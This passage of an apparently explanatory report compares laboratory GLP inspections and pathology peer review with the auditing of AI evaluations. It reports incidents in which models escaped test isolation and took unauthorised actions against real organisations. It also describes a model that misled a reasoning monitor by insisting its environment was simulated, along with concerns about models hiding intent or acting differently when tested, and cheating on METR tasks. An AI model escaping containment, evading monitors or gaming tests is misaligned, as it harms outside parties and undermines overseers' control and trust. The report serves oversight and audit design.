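| Trigger | The timetable of one study, especially its riskiest or newest steps | A periodic schedule | A periodic schedule for a frequent procedure |
| What the inspector watches and reads | Staff at work on that study; its plan, raw data and final report | Rooms, instruments and computer systems; maintenance, training and archive records | Staff carrying out the procedure on whichever study is under way; the written procedure |
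| Who receives the report | Management and the study director | Management, with the outcome passed to all study directors | Management and the directors of all studies that use the procedure |
| Counterpart in AI | The launch, grading and exclusions of one evaluation | Isolation, access rights, logging and computing capacity | A harness or grading pipeline used in many evaluations |

Each report gives the scope and dates of the inspection, includes the inspector's signature, and describes any faults clearly enough for the inspected staff to understand them. The OECD allows checklists, as long as the inspector can also look at things that aren't on the list. The study director deals with faults in a study or a repeated process, and management usually deals with faults in the facility.

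### The critical phases of one study

An inspector can't watch all 90 days of the rat study, so the unit chooses its **critical phases**, the steps on which the study's quality and reliability depend. These might be the preparation of the doses, the first day of dosing and the final dissections. The unit should consult the study director or another expert when choosing, because they will know better where the method tends to go wrong.

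The OECD advises inspecting even a simple task if the laboratory has never done it before or rarely does it. A complicated task that has gone smoothly for years may not be critical and may need only occasional inspection. The inspector checks that staff have the plan and written procedures where they are working, follow them, and record data properly. The inspector may also check staff qualifications and the calibration of the instruments.

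The OECD expects inspectors to be physically present and accepts video calls only in exceptional situations. This rule doesn't suit AI evaluations well, because an inspector who sits beside an engineer sees little of what happens on the servers. Running her own checks on the live system would be a closer equivalent. At the launch of the simulated-network evaluation, for example, she would read the checkpoint's hash and the harness version from the system itself, not from the engineer's notes. She would also try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the network, which should have no internet access under the protocol.

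The launch is probably the most important phase to inspect, since a wrong setting there affects every later run. The exclusion of runs is also worth inspecting. In the same example, an analyst wrongly excluded two failures, and an inspector could have found this by reading two logs.

### Systems that many evaluations share

A facility-based inspection can cover almost anything that supports a laboratory's studies, including staff training, computer systems, archives and outside suppliers. Four areas matter most for an AI developer.

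- **Isolation:** whether a model under test can reach anything outside its environment.
- **Access rights:** who can start a run, change a setting or delete a record.
- **Logging:** whether every run leaves a complete transcript.
- **Compute:** whether the servers deliver the planned budget, or cut off long runs when they are busy.

The inspector can test most of these directly. She could start a dummy run and see whether its transcript reaches the archive, then try to delete the transcript from an ordinary evaluator's account.

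The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) would add several items to her list. This cybersecurity agency advises organisations that test AI models to limit the models' permissions, use short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and practise emergency shutdowns. It warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Although the guidance is for senior leaders and technical teams, an auditor can check each of these points. She could test the shutdown by asking the operators to stop a run and timing how long they take.

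All study directors need to know the outcome of an inspection of a shared system, because a fault in it may have damaged their results. If the inspector finds that the log server lost entries for two days in May, each director has to check whether any of her runs took place on those days. Management can repair the server, but it may not know which studies used it.

### When one inspection can cover many short studies

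Some laboratory tests last only a few days, and a busy laboratory may run the same one for dozens of customers. The OECD accepts process-based inspection for tasks that vary little and that staff repeat so often that inspecting them in each study would be inefficient or impractical. Once a quarter, for example, the quality assurance unit might watch technicians prepare samples and count that visit towards all the studies that use the method. Some studies will then finish without an inspector having seen any of their experimental work.

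The unit still has to inspect every final report that claims GLP compliance, and it has to monitor the study plans. A laboratory can write one general plan for a series of short tests and add a brief supplement for each, naming the substance, the dates and the study director. The unit may check the general plan periodically but must check every supplement. A new or unusual procedure doesn't qualify for process-based inspection until it has become routine and the unit is confident in how staff carry it out.

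The FDA rule has no such exception, so the unit must inspect each study, however short. The EPA's parallel rule also requires an inspection of each study. The OECD acknowledges that some monitoring authorities want part of the experimental work of every study inspected and don't accept process-based inspection as a substitute.

An AI developer could reasonably use both approaches. If a team runs the same automated multiple-choice test on a new checkpoint every week, periodic inspections of the pipeline should be enough, because inspecting each run would add very little. A cyber or biological evaluation that could delay a release should get its own inspection, as the FDA requires for each laboratory study.

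According to the OECD, one of the main challenges in process-based inspection is making sure that the inspector sees what normally happens. A technician may work more carefully when an inspector is in the room, and watching an experienced technician reveals little about how a new one works. The same is true of people who grade AI evaluations. Automated graders are easier to inspect in this respect because they run the same code whether or not anybody is watching.

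But developers change software much more often than laboratories change how they dose rats. In the simulated-network example, harness version 4.3 cut off output that version 4.2 had shown in full, so an inspection of 4.2 would not have caught the problem. The inspection report should therefore name the version it covers and should no longer apply once the version changes.

In April 2026, Anthropic did something similar to a process-based inspection of the environments it uses to train models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including broken tasks and misconfigurations, and required staff to fix and re-certify them before using them again.

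Human reviewers had nevertheless dismissed some of the automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The OECD has a partial safeguard against this. Staff send their response to each finding back to the quality assurance unit, which checks that they have dealt with the problem, so the person who dismisses a finding doesn't make the final decision on it.

### Setting the frequency by risk

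OECD document No. 23 doesn't set how often a unit must carry out inspections. It suggests that the laboratory assess the risk of each activity by considering how likely a problem is, how easily staff would notice it, and how much it would harm the data or the laboratory's compliance. Management has to approve the assessment. The unit then spends most of its time where the remaining risk is highest, an approach also used in clinical trials.

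The OECD gives the example of a laboratory where staff identify specimen tubes by hand before analysis. The laboratory could have a second person check the labels, which would catch more mistakes, or replace the manual step with a validated barcode reader, which would prevent some of them. Either change reduces the risk of attributing a result to the wrong specimen, so the quality assurance unit can inspect that step less often or less thoroughly, though it can't stop inspecting it altogether.

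Selecting the checkpoint for an AI evaluation is much like labelling a tube. If an engineer types in the checkpoint's name, the quality assurance unit should check the name at every launch. If the harness won't start unless the checkpoint's hash matches the protocol, the unit could instead test that hash check every few months.

Laboratories also use past deviations and inspection findings in their next assessment, and may reassess sooner if they adopt new technology, take on a heavier workload or lose key staff. A good record in one department doesn't justify fewer inspections in another that does the same job differently. Government inspectors can review all this, since the OECD expects them to verify that the quality assurance unit's audits are frequent enough.

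Past records are a less reliable guide for AI, because the models being tested keep getting more capable. An environment may have an open connection for a year without trouble because no model in it has been able to do much with the connection. The next model may be able to, in which case the clean record reflects the weakness of the earlier models more than the quality of the environment. The OECD lists an unusual test substance as a reason to inspect a study individually. A developer should probably treat each substantially more capable model as an unusual test substance, and inspect the isolation of its environment again even if nobody has changed a setting.

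### What a random sample can find

Inspectors often have to sample, whether they are choosing transcripts to read or studies to audit. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the items contain a defect and the inspector picks *n* of them independently at random. Each item has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one defect is therefore:

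1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defective item, an inspector must check at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) randomly chosen items, where *p* is the proportion that are defective. That is 59 items if 5 percent are defective and 299 if 1 percent are. For small defect rates, 3 / *p* is a good approximation.

This assumes that the inspector recognises every defect she reads, which is optimistic for long transcripts. If she notices only half of them, a true defect rate of 5 percent is effectively 2.5 percent, and a sample of 59 transcripts gives her a 78 percent chance of finding at least one defect instead of 95 percent. She would need 119 transcripts to restore the 95 percent chance.

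Sampling is much worse at finding a single bad study. Suppose a laboratory has completed 40 studies and falsified one of them. An inspector who audits eight at random has a 20 percent chance of picking the falsified one, and she would have to audit 38 to reach 95 percent. If the laboratory falsified one study in 40 every year and she audited eight at random each year, she would have about a one in three chance of missing all of the falsified studies over five years. She can improve these odds if she has reason to suspect a particular study, such as a complaint or results that look too tidy. The possibility of an audit may also deter some people from cheating, but the formula doesn't measure that.

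Independent sampling matters a great deal in AI evaluations because faults tend to cluster. Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations of 100 runs each, and one evaluation has the wrong settings throughout, so 1 percent of the 10,000 transcripts are faulty. An inspector who reads 300 transcripts drawn at random from the whole collection has about a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty one. If she instead reads all 300 transcripts from three randomly chosen evaluations, her chance is only 3 percent. Reading one transcript from each evaluation would be better than either method, since it takes only 100 transcripts and is certain to include a faulty one.

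### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A facility-based inspection would probably not have prevented this, because an inspector would have found the environment isolated, as planned.

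The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in, or in contact with, an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on, and neither company knew.

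A facility-based inspection would have been the most likely type to catch this. An inspector who tried to reach an outside address from one of the affected machines would have succeeded, and would have known at once that something was wrong. A study-based inspection of the launch would have worked equally well if it had included the same test. An inspector who only read the documents would have missed the problem, because they described the environment as isolated. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating every access path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now asks outside partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

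Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would have been a poor substitute for inspecting the environment. Only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a random sample of 299 would have about a 1.3 percent chance of including at least one. An inspector would need to read roughly 55,000 transcripts to have a 95 percent chance. In August, Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The six runs were rare because a model had to find the open connection and use it to attack something. The connection was open whether or not a model used it, so an inspector could have found it far more easily by checking the environment than by searching transcripts for attacks.

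The review also depended on a complete list of runs, and Anthropic's first list was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for its Claude model to review, and the company found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

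The sampling formula doesn't account for records that are missing from the list. The OECD tells quality assurance units to begin by defining the "inspection universe", meaning everything that might need an inspection. For an AI developer, this would have to include evaluations run on other companies' machines.

In the same assessment, Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the incidents, including some that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These would have missed the most worrying case, because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. A person reading the transcript could make the same mistake. Network records are better evidence of where a model's traffic went than the model's own account.

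### Who inspects an outside evaluator

An inspection of Anthropic's own servers would have missed the fault, because the environment was at Irregular. ComplexDiscovery, a trade site, reports that Irregular also operated the environments involved in a disclosure by Meta and an incident with OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 4 August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let its models reach the public internet and that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. One good facility-based inspection at Irregular might therefore have protected several developers.

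When several sites share a study, GLP requires the laboratory in charge to make sure that each site is inspected, either by its own quality assurance staff or by the lead unit. A site must send its facility-based inspection reports to the study director only if the findings could compromise the study, but the director and the lead unit may ask about them. Under this rule, Irregular would have had to tell the developers if its own inspection had found the open connection, because the connection contradicted a stated condition of the tests.

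If Irregular only supplied the environment and the developer ran the test, Irregular would count as a supplier, and the developer's management would have to check its quality system. In practice the two companies' roles overlapped, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between them. Their agreement should therefore state who tests the isolation and when.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

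*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers an AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. In 10 of the runs, models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no resulting harm.

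AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, partly so they could download tools. A facility-based inspector would have found the connection open, checked the plan and recorded no deviation. The evaluation could have received a clean quality assurance statement while the models were acting against real people.

An inspector might still have noticed some weaknesses. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt so that it implied there was no solution within the intended scope. A study-based inspection at launch could have caught this by comparing the prompt with the plan. Correcting the prompt would probably have helped, but it might not have prevented the incident, because some models acted the same way even with the right instructions. The inspector could also have asked why this evaluation lacked the finer network controls that AISI says it already used in all its other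 evaluations.

AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. A periodic risk review under OECD document No. 23 would have required management to reconsider it, and an inspector could have reported that the last review was older than the models under test. The inspector could not have overruled the managers if they had reviewed the decision and kept it.

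AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work, after tightening its control of internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations. AISI had also committed to granting internet access only with an active justification. An inspector could check before each launch that somebody has written and signed the justification, but a security specialist would have to judge whether the reasons were good enough.

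## Second reviews of expert judgment, from pathology slides to AI transcripts

When a pathologist looks at a slice of rat liver under a microscope and records a benign tumour, a quality assurance unit can check that the slice came from the right rat and that the report gives the same diagnosis. It can't check whether the growth is a tumour, because the pathologist's diagnosis is the original observation. The unit could only compare the diagnosis with the slide, and reading the slide takes another pathologist.

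Laboratories often bring in a second pathologist, a practice known as **pathology peer review**. GLP does not strictly require it, but most of the authorities that receive safety studies expect some, according to the OECD's *Guidance on the GLP Requirements for Peer Review of Histopathology* (2014, No. 16 in its GLP series).

### How one pathologist checks another

The study pathologist reads the slides, and then the reviewer reads a subset. *Recommendations for pathology peer review* (2010) leaves the choice of material to the reviewer, which makes sense because the study pathologist could otherwise leave out the slides she was least sure of. The OECD wants the study plan to explain the selection well enough that someone could reconstruct it later, and to allow more slides to be added if something unexpected turns up. In the 90-day rat study, the plan might call for reviewing every suspected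 tumour and all the livers from the control and highest-dose groups.

FDA's *Pathology Peer Review in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2021), which is nonbinding guidance, allows the review either before or after the study pathologist signs the pathology report. In a **contemporaneous** review, which takes place before she signs, she should already have written down her diagnoses and interpretations but can still change them. In a **retrospective** review, which takes place after she signs, any change requires an amendment to her report. Companies mostly use contemporaneous review. The toxicology division of NIEHS (2026), a US government research institute, mostly uses retrospective review, which involves much more paperwork because the reviewers must document what changed from the original report and why.

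If the two pathologists disagree, they discuss the slides and usually settle on a diagnosis. If they can't agree, the laboratory follows its written procedure for disputes and may send the slides to an independent expert or a panel called a **pathology working group**. Under the FDA's guidance, the final study report includes the panel's report as a separate document.

The reviewer also signs a short memo for the final report. The FDA expects the memo to list the tissues and animals examined, the reason for choosing them, the dates, the documents used, and whether the two pathologists agreed. The reviewer should not sign the pathology report, because the study pathologist alone is responsible for it. A quality assurance unit can check nearly everything in the memo against the study's records without expertise in pathology.

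### How much of the discussion to record

Suppose the study pathologist first counts six liver tumours in the high-dose group. After a phone call with the reviewer, she decides that two are harmless overgrowths and signs a report with four. Pathologists and quality assurance staff have disagreed for years about whether readers should be told about the original six. *GIQAR position paper on pathology peer review*, from an Italian quality assurance group, traces the debate to findings in FDA warning letters, after which associations on both sides published position papers.

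In its draft guidance, the FDA wanted the reviewer to document a difference of interpretation before discussing it with the study pathologist, according to the text quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Under the more lenient final version, the pathology report doesn't need to mention changes that result from a contemporaneous review, because the FDA considers them a normal part of reaching a diagnosis. The laboratory should still keep records of communications about differences of opinion.

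The OECD asks for somewhat more. If the reviewer's findings differed significantly from the original interpretation, the final report should describe how the pathologists handled the difference and what changed. The laboratory must also keep all correspondence about the slides between the sponsor, its own staff and the reviewer, including minutes of calls. The reviewer's notes on individual slides can normally be discarded.

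The argument for leaving early opinions out is reasonable, and it resembles the FDA's argument for not routinely reading a quality assurance unit's findings. A pathologist who expects a regulator to see every change of mind may defend a mistaken first opinion. But in the example, the change from six tumours to four could affect whether the drug looks safe, and an American reader might learn only that both pathologists agreed on four.

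The omission matters more when the reviewer works for the sponsor. Sponsors often have a good reason to choose the reviewer, who may have seen the same drug's effects in several earlier studies. But that reviewer may also work for the company that wants the drug approved, and the study pathologist may depend on that company for future work. RQA, a British association for quality professionals, has published questions to the UK regulator that refer to a trend of sponsors withdrawing their pathology work from GLP monitoring programmes. The OECD allows peer review outside GLP, but the plan must justify it and the study director must disclose it.

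The FDA suggests keeping an audit trail or locking the study pathologist's diagnoses in an electronic system before the review begins. The US National Toxicology Program locks them (Herbert, 2019, *NTP Study PFOA Chronic Toxicity and Carcinogenicity with and without Perinatal Exposure*). Locking seems clearly better than relying on the pathologists' memories, since it preserves the first opinion without preventing anyone from changing it.

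Searle had two readings of the same rat slides and sent the FDA only the favourable one, which shows that sponsors can have an incentive to withhold unfavourable readings. Documented cases of a sponsor's reviewer persuading a study pathologist to drop a diagnosis are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a conversation would usually happen before anyone had signed anything and so might leave no record.

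### How often a second reading changes the diagnosis

Published change rates for toxicology studies are also hard to find, perhaps partly because laboratories don't have to report the changes made in contemporaneous reviews. The available figures come from human medicine. *The need for specialist review of pathology in paediatric cancer* reports that a panel amended 348 of 2,104 original diagnoses, or 16.5 percent. In 23 other cases, the panel decided that a supposedly malignant growth was not a tumour.

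*Changes in multidisciplinary team decisions in a high volume head and neck oncological center* collects results from other studies. Second opinions changed the diagnosis in 1.4 percent of 6,000 cases in one study and in 20 percent of cases in another, while a third found major changes in 6 percent of 715 cases. The rates vary partly because the studies cover different diseases and count different kinds of change. None of them would transfer directly to rat livers, but second reviews by toxicologic pathologists probably change some diagnoses too.

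A change doesn't prove that the second reader was right. In the childhood cancer study, the panel agreed more often with diagnoses from a specialist children's hospital than with those from general pathologists, which at least suggests that relevant experience helps.

### Judgments in AI evaluations

AI evaluators make similar judgments whenever a computer program can't check the answer. A virologist grading a model's advice on a failed experiment has to decide whether a vague but roughly correct suggestion deserves credit. In an alignment evaluation, someone has to distinguish deception from honest mistakes. Finally, the developer decides whether the results together mean the model has stayed below a threshold.

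Such decisions can affect the result more than anything else does. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long a person would need. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts it classified as cheating as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts the test. A quality assurance unit could confirm that METR applied either rule correctly, but couldn't decide which rule METR should use.

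### Measuring agreement between graders

One way to find out how much a grade depends on the grader is to have two people grade the same material independently and compare their answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two graders who both rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each grader had used each label as many times as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

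Suppose two reviewers each read the same 200 transcripts and decide whether the model deceived its user.

| | Second reviewer: deceptive | Second reviewer: not deceptive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer: deceptive | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First reviewer: not deceptive | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 184 transcripts, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Each calls 10 percent of the transcripts deceptive, so by chance they would both say "deceptive" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases and both say "not deceptive" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. That makes *p*ₑ 0.82, and kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. If each had called half of the transcripts deceptive, with the same agreement, kappa would have been 0.84.

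The childhood cancer panel also agreed with 92 percent of the original diagnoses of kidney tumours, with a kappa of 0.68, which *The need for specialist review of pathology in paediatric cancer* describes as only moderate agreement beyond chance. For the transcripts, it is also worth reporting that at least one reviewer called 28 of them deceptive, but both did so for only 12. A developer that published "92 percent agreement" would be telling the truth, but most readers would probably assume the reviewers agreed more closely than these figures show.

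The second reviewer's sample needs to include transcripts that the first reviewer did not flag, because rereading only the flagged ones can lower the count but not raise it. In the example, a developer short of time might ask the second reviewer to reread only the 20 transcripts that the first reviewer had flagged as deceptive. She would clear eight of them, and the count would fall to 12. On the full set she would also have counted 20, because she would have flagged eight transcripts that the first reviewer did not.

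Kappa measures only agreement, so two graders with the same blind spot can get a perfect score and both be wrong. A quality assurance unit can still audit how the score was produced. It can check that the graders worked separately, that the system locked their first grades before they talked, and that the report states how well they agreed before the discussion as well as their final consensus.

### METR's review of OpenAI's methods

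METR's reviews for OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest AI developers have come to pathology peer review, but METR mostly examined methods and arguments and did not report regrading the transcripts.

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve, OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI shared a draft paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from the same procedure on an older model, o4-mini. Its researchers also met with the reviewers. OpenAI limited the recommendations to improvements it could make in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

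METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight, plus one that METR considered only partly addressed. The difference is small, but it shows that deciding whether a recommendation has been adopted can also need a second review.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so it could strongly affect whether OpenAI classified a model as having "High" capability. METR asked for extra checks. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran it on all the models.

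OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for "High". It first answered that it makes the decision holistically, and later said that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry. It did not share these thresholds with METR. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurements but could not check how OpenAI turned them into a decision.

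### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic asked METR to review its conclusions too. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review and an internal one alongside the report.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic initially answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop doing so, and monitors that read its reasoning would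 then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees knew, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might recognise a test, or pursue a bad aim, without mentioning either in its reasoning. During the review, METR's list of problems fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, though some on the final list were new.

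METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but had two major objections, that Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, and that it had little evidence on the upper limit of what the model could do alone. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR published reviews of both versions with a list of what it had removed, which is more than the FDA asks of pathologists in a contemporaneous review.

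Much of the second objection concerned a survey. Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR understood that all five had changed their answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects that account, based on what METR had learned by May. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to fix the wording.

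A quality assurance unit could have caught the miscount by comparing 16 questionnaires and the follow-up messages with one sentence in the report. It took someone who understood the argument to object that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance. The result would have looked the same if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 percent. Anthropic had also followed up only with the people who gave worrying answers, which has the same flaw as rereading only the flagged transcripts. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

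In May, METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it. METR's confidence in the conclusion came largely from its own tests and from months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. A one-line statement that the reviewer concurred, which the OECD would usually accept for a rat study, would have left out most of this.

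The developers also had some control over what METR published. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the gpt-oss review, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper. Anthropic could have vetoed both 2026 reviews. In March, METR only reworded one minor point to protect confidential information, and in May Anthropic made no redactions. An unused veto can still affect a review, since reviewers may soften a criticism in advance, although METR's May verdict was not soft. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an industry-level assessment, had no right of approval. Embedded assessments might also let reviewers examine more of the evidence themselves instead of relying on a developer's answers.

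### When the experts are wrong or disagree

A second reviewer needs to be at least roughly as capable as whoever or whatever produced the work under review, which is becoming harder to guarantee. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. They graded numerical answers because using a language model to compare formulas would have added another source of error. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the experts who had supplied those problems rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

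In a dangerous-capability evaluation, mistakes like these in the answer key would make a model look less dangerous than it is. They also matter more as models improve. If three of a key's 50 answers are wrong, most of a weak model's 25 failures will be real, but a perfect model will be marked wrong only on those three questions. The protocol should therefore require an expert to recheck a strong model's apparent failures, along with a sample of its successes so that the check can lower the score as well as raise it.

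Experts often disagree about questions such as whether a safety argument is good enough, and they can't settle such disputes by redoing a calculation, as physicists can. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, about what coin flips would produce.

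The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a judgment, agreement with people outside the discussion reached 68 percent. Discussion alone doesn't seem to have helped, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent afterwards. The final benchmark kept only 92 pairs of proposals with a confident judge and a clear gap in scores, and Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement on these at 77 percent. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, and the other models' results were within the margin of error of chance.

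The people may have done poorly partly because they were rushed. A commenter on the online post *TASTE* worked out that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models also had little chance to think or look anything up. Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from grading a transcript, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But deciding whether a threshold has been crossed is probably closer to judging a proposal than to checking a calculation. AI tools may be good enough for routine checks of settings and totals, but a developer would need much better evidence than this before letting a model break a tie between two experts. If the experts still disagree after a careful review, the report should give both opinions and the reasons for them.

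## Outside inspectors, penalties and public oversight

Managers can ignore both their own quality assurance unit and a second reviewer. In a GLP laboratory this is risky, because a government inspector may later examine the same records and a regulator may refuse to use the study. AI developers have faced much less risk of this kind. During 2026 outsiders began working inside some of the companies, and governments added new duties, but hardly any of these outsiders do what a GLP inspector does.

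### Inspections and study audits

Countries in the OECD's system run monitoring authorities, and some have more than one. In the United States, the FDA and the EPA each inspect laboratories under their own rules. Under OECD guidance, inspectors have two jobs, often done in one visit. In a test facility inspection, they walk through the laboratory, interview staff and examine its procedures, equipment, archive and quality assurance programme. In a study audit, they compare a finished study's report with its protocol and raw data. They also look for practices that damaged the data without leaving a trace in the report.

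FDA inspectors may visit a laboratory routinely or because the agency suspects a problem. The laboratory must let them see and copy its records, and if it refuses, the FDA will not consider its studies. The agency had no such power over IBT.

An equivalent audit of the simulated-network evaluation would start from the reported result, "11 successes in 40 runs". The inspector would ask for the signed protocol and a list of every run. On finding 54 runs, she would ask why the main result counts only 40. She would then read the logs of a few successes and failures, recompute the total, and check that the quality assurance unit has records for the inspection dates listed in its statement.

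Inspectors see only a small part of laboratories' work. The FDA made only 37 GLP inspections in fiscal 2024, and each visit covers a sample of a laboratory's studies. Certification doesn't rule out misconduct either, as the allegations against LPT Hamburg, a certified laboratory, suggest. The system therefore depends heavily on what happens to laboratories that are caught.

### Rejected studies and disqualified laboratories

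The FDA can start with written observations, move on to a warning letter, and then refuse to accept particular studies. In 2025 it announced that it would reject all study data from Mid-Link and Huatongwei, the laboratories with the invented weights and the photocopied data, until they had dealt with the problems.

Formal disqualification is the last resort. Under the FDA rule, the commissioner must find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that a lighter response has failed or probably would. The laboratory can ask for a hearing first. After disqualification, the FDA disregards the laboratory's new studies until the laboratory shows that it will comply. The FDA can also exclude old studies unless someone shows that the violations didn't affect them.

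The sponsor bears much of the loss. If the FDA rejects the 90-day rat study, the drug company has to pay for another one and loses several months. Sponsors therefore have a good reason to check a laboratory before hiring it, so the 37 inspections probably influence laboratories well beyond those inspected.

Under the rule, a sponsor keeps any duty it had to submit a study's results even if the laboratory is disqualified, so it can't use the disqualification to hide unfavorable findings. A badly run study can't establish that a drug is safe, but it may still contain evidence of harm. If a faulty evaluation suggests that an AI model is dangerous, the developer should likewise report both the result and the fault.

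The rejection is much harder to copy, because a developer generally doesn't need anyone to accept its evaluations before it releases a model.

### The Mutual Acceptance of Data

Inspections also help laboratories get their studies accepted abroad. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), participating countries must accept one another's GLP studies if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines, a collection of more than 160 agreed methods. A study therefore does not have to be repeated for each participating country's assessment.

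In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, largely by avoiding repeated tests. The OECD runs the system, so it has an interest in the result. The estimate also covers agreed test methods and GLP together, so it doesn't isolate the savings from inspections.

Countries agree to accept each other's data, but each interprets the results itself. A regulator in Japan can't demand that a German laboratory repeat its rat study, but it can conclude from the same liver weights that the safe dose is lower than its German counterpart decided. The arrangement works only if the Japanese regulator trusts German inspectors, so the OECD has a companion decision on compliance monitoring, and teams of inspectors from other countries visit and evaluate each national programme.

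A developer that sells one model in Britain, the EU and the United States might like a similar arrangement. But governments have no agreed set of AI tests with the standing of the OECD's guidelines, and no AI inspectors whose findings other countries have promised to trust. The closest thing to agreed tests is advice such as the International Network's document on automated evaluations.

Even if they had both, discouraging repeated tests might be a mistake. A second rat study is expensive, kills more animals and usually adds little. AI evaluations are often cheaper to repeat, and another team may find a prompt or tool that brings out a capability the first team missed. Governments would do better to accept one another's audits of the records while staying free to test the model again.

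### What the law requires

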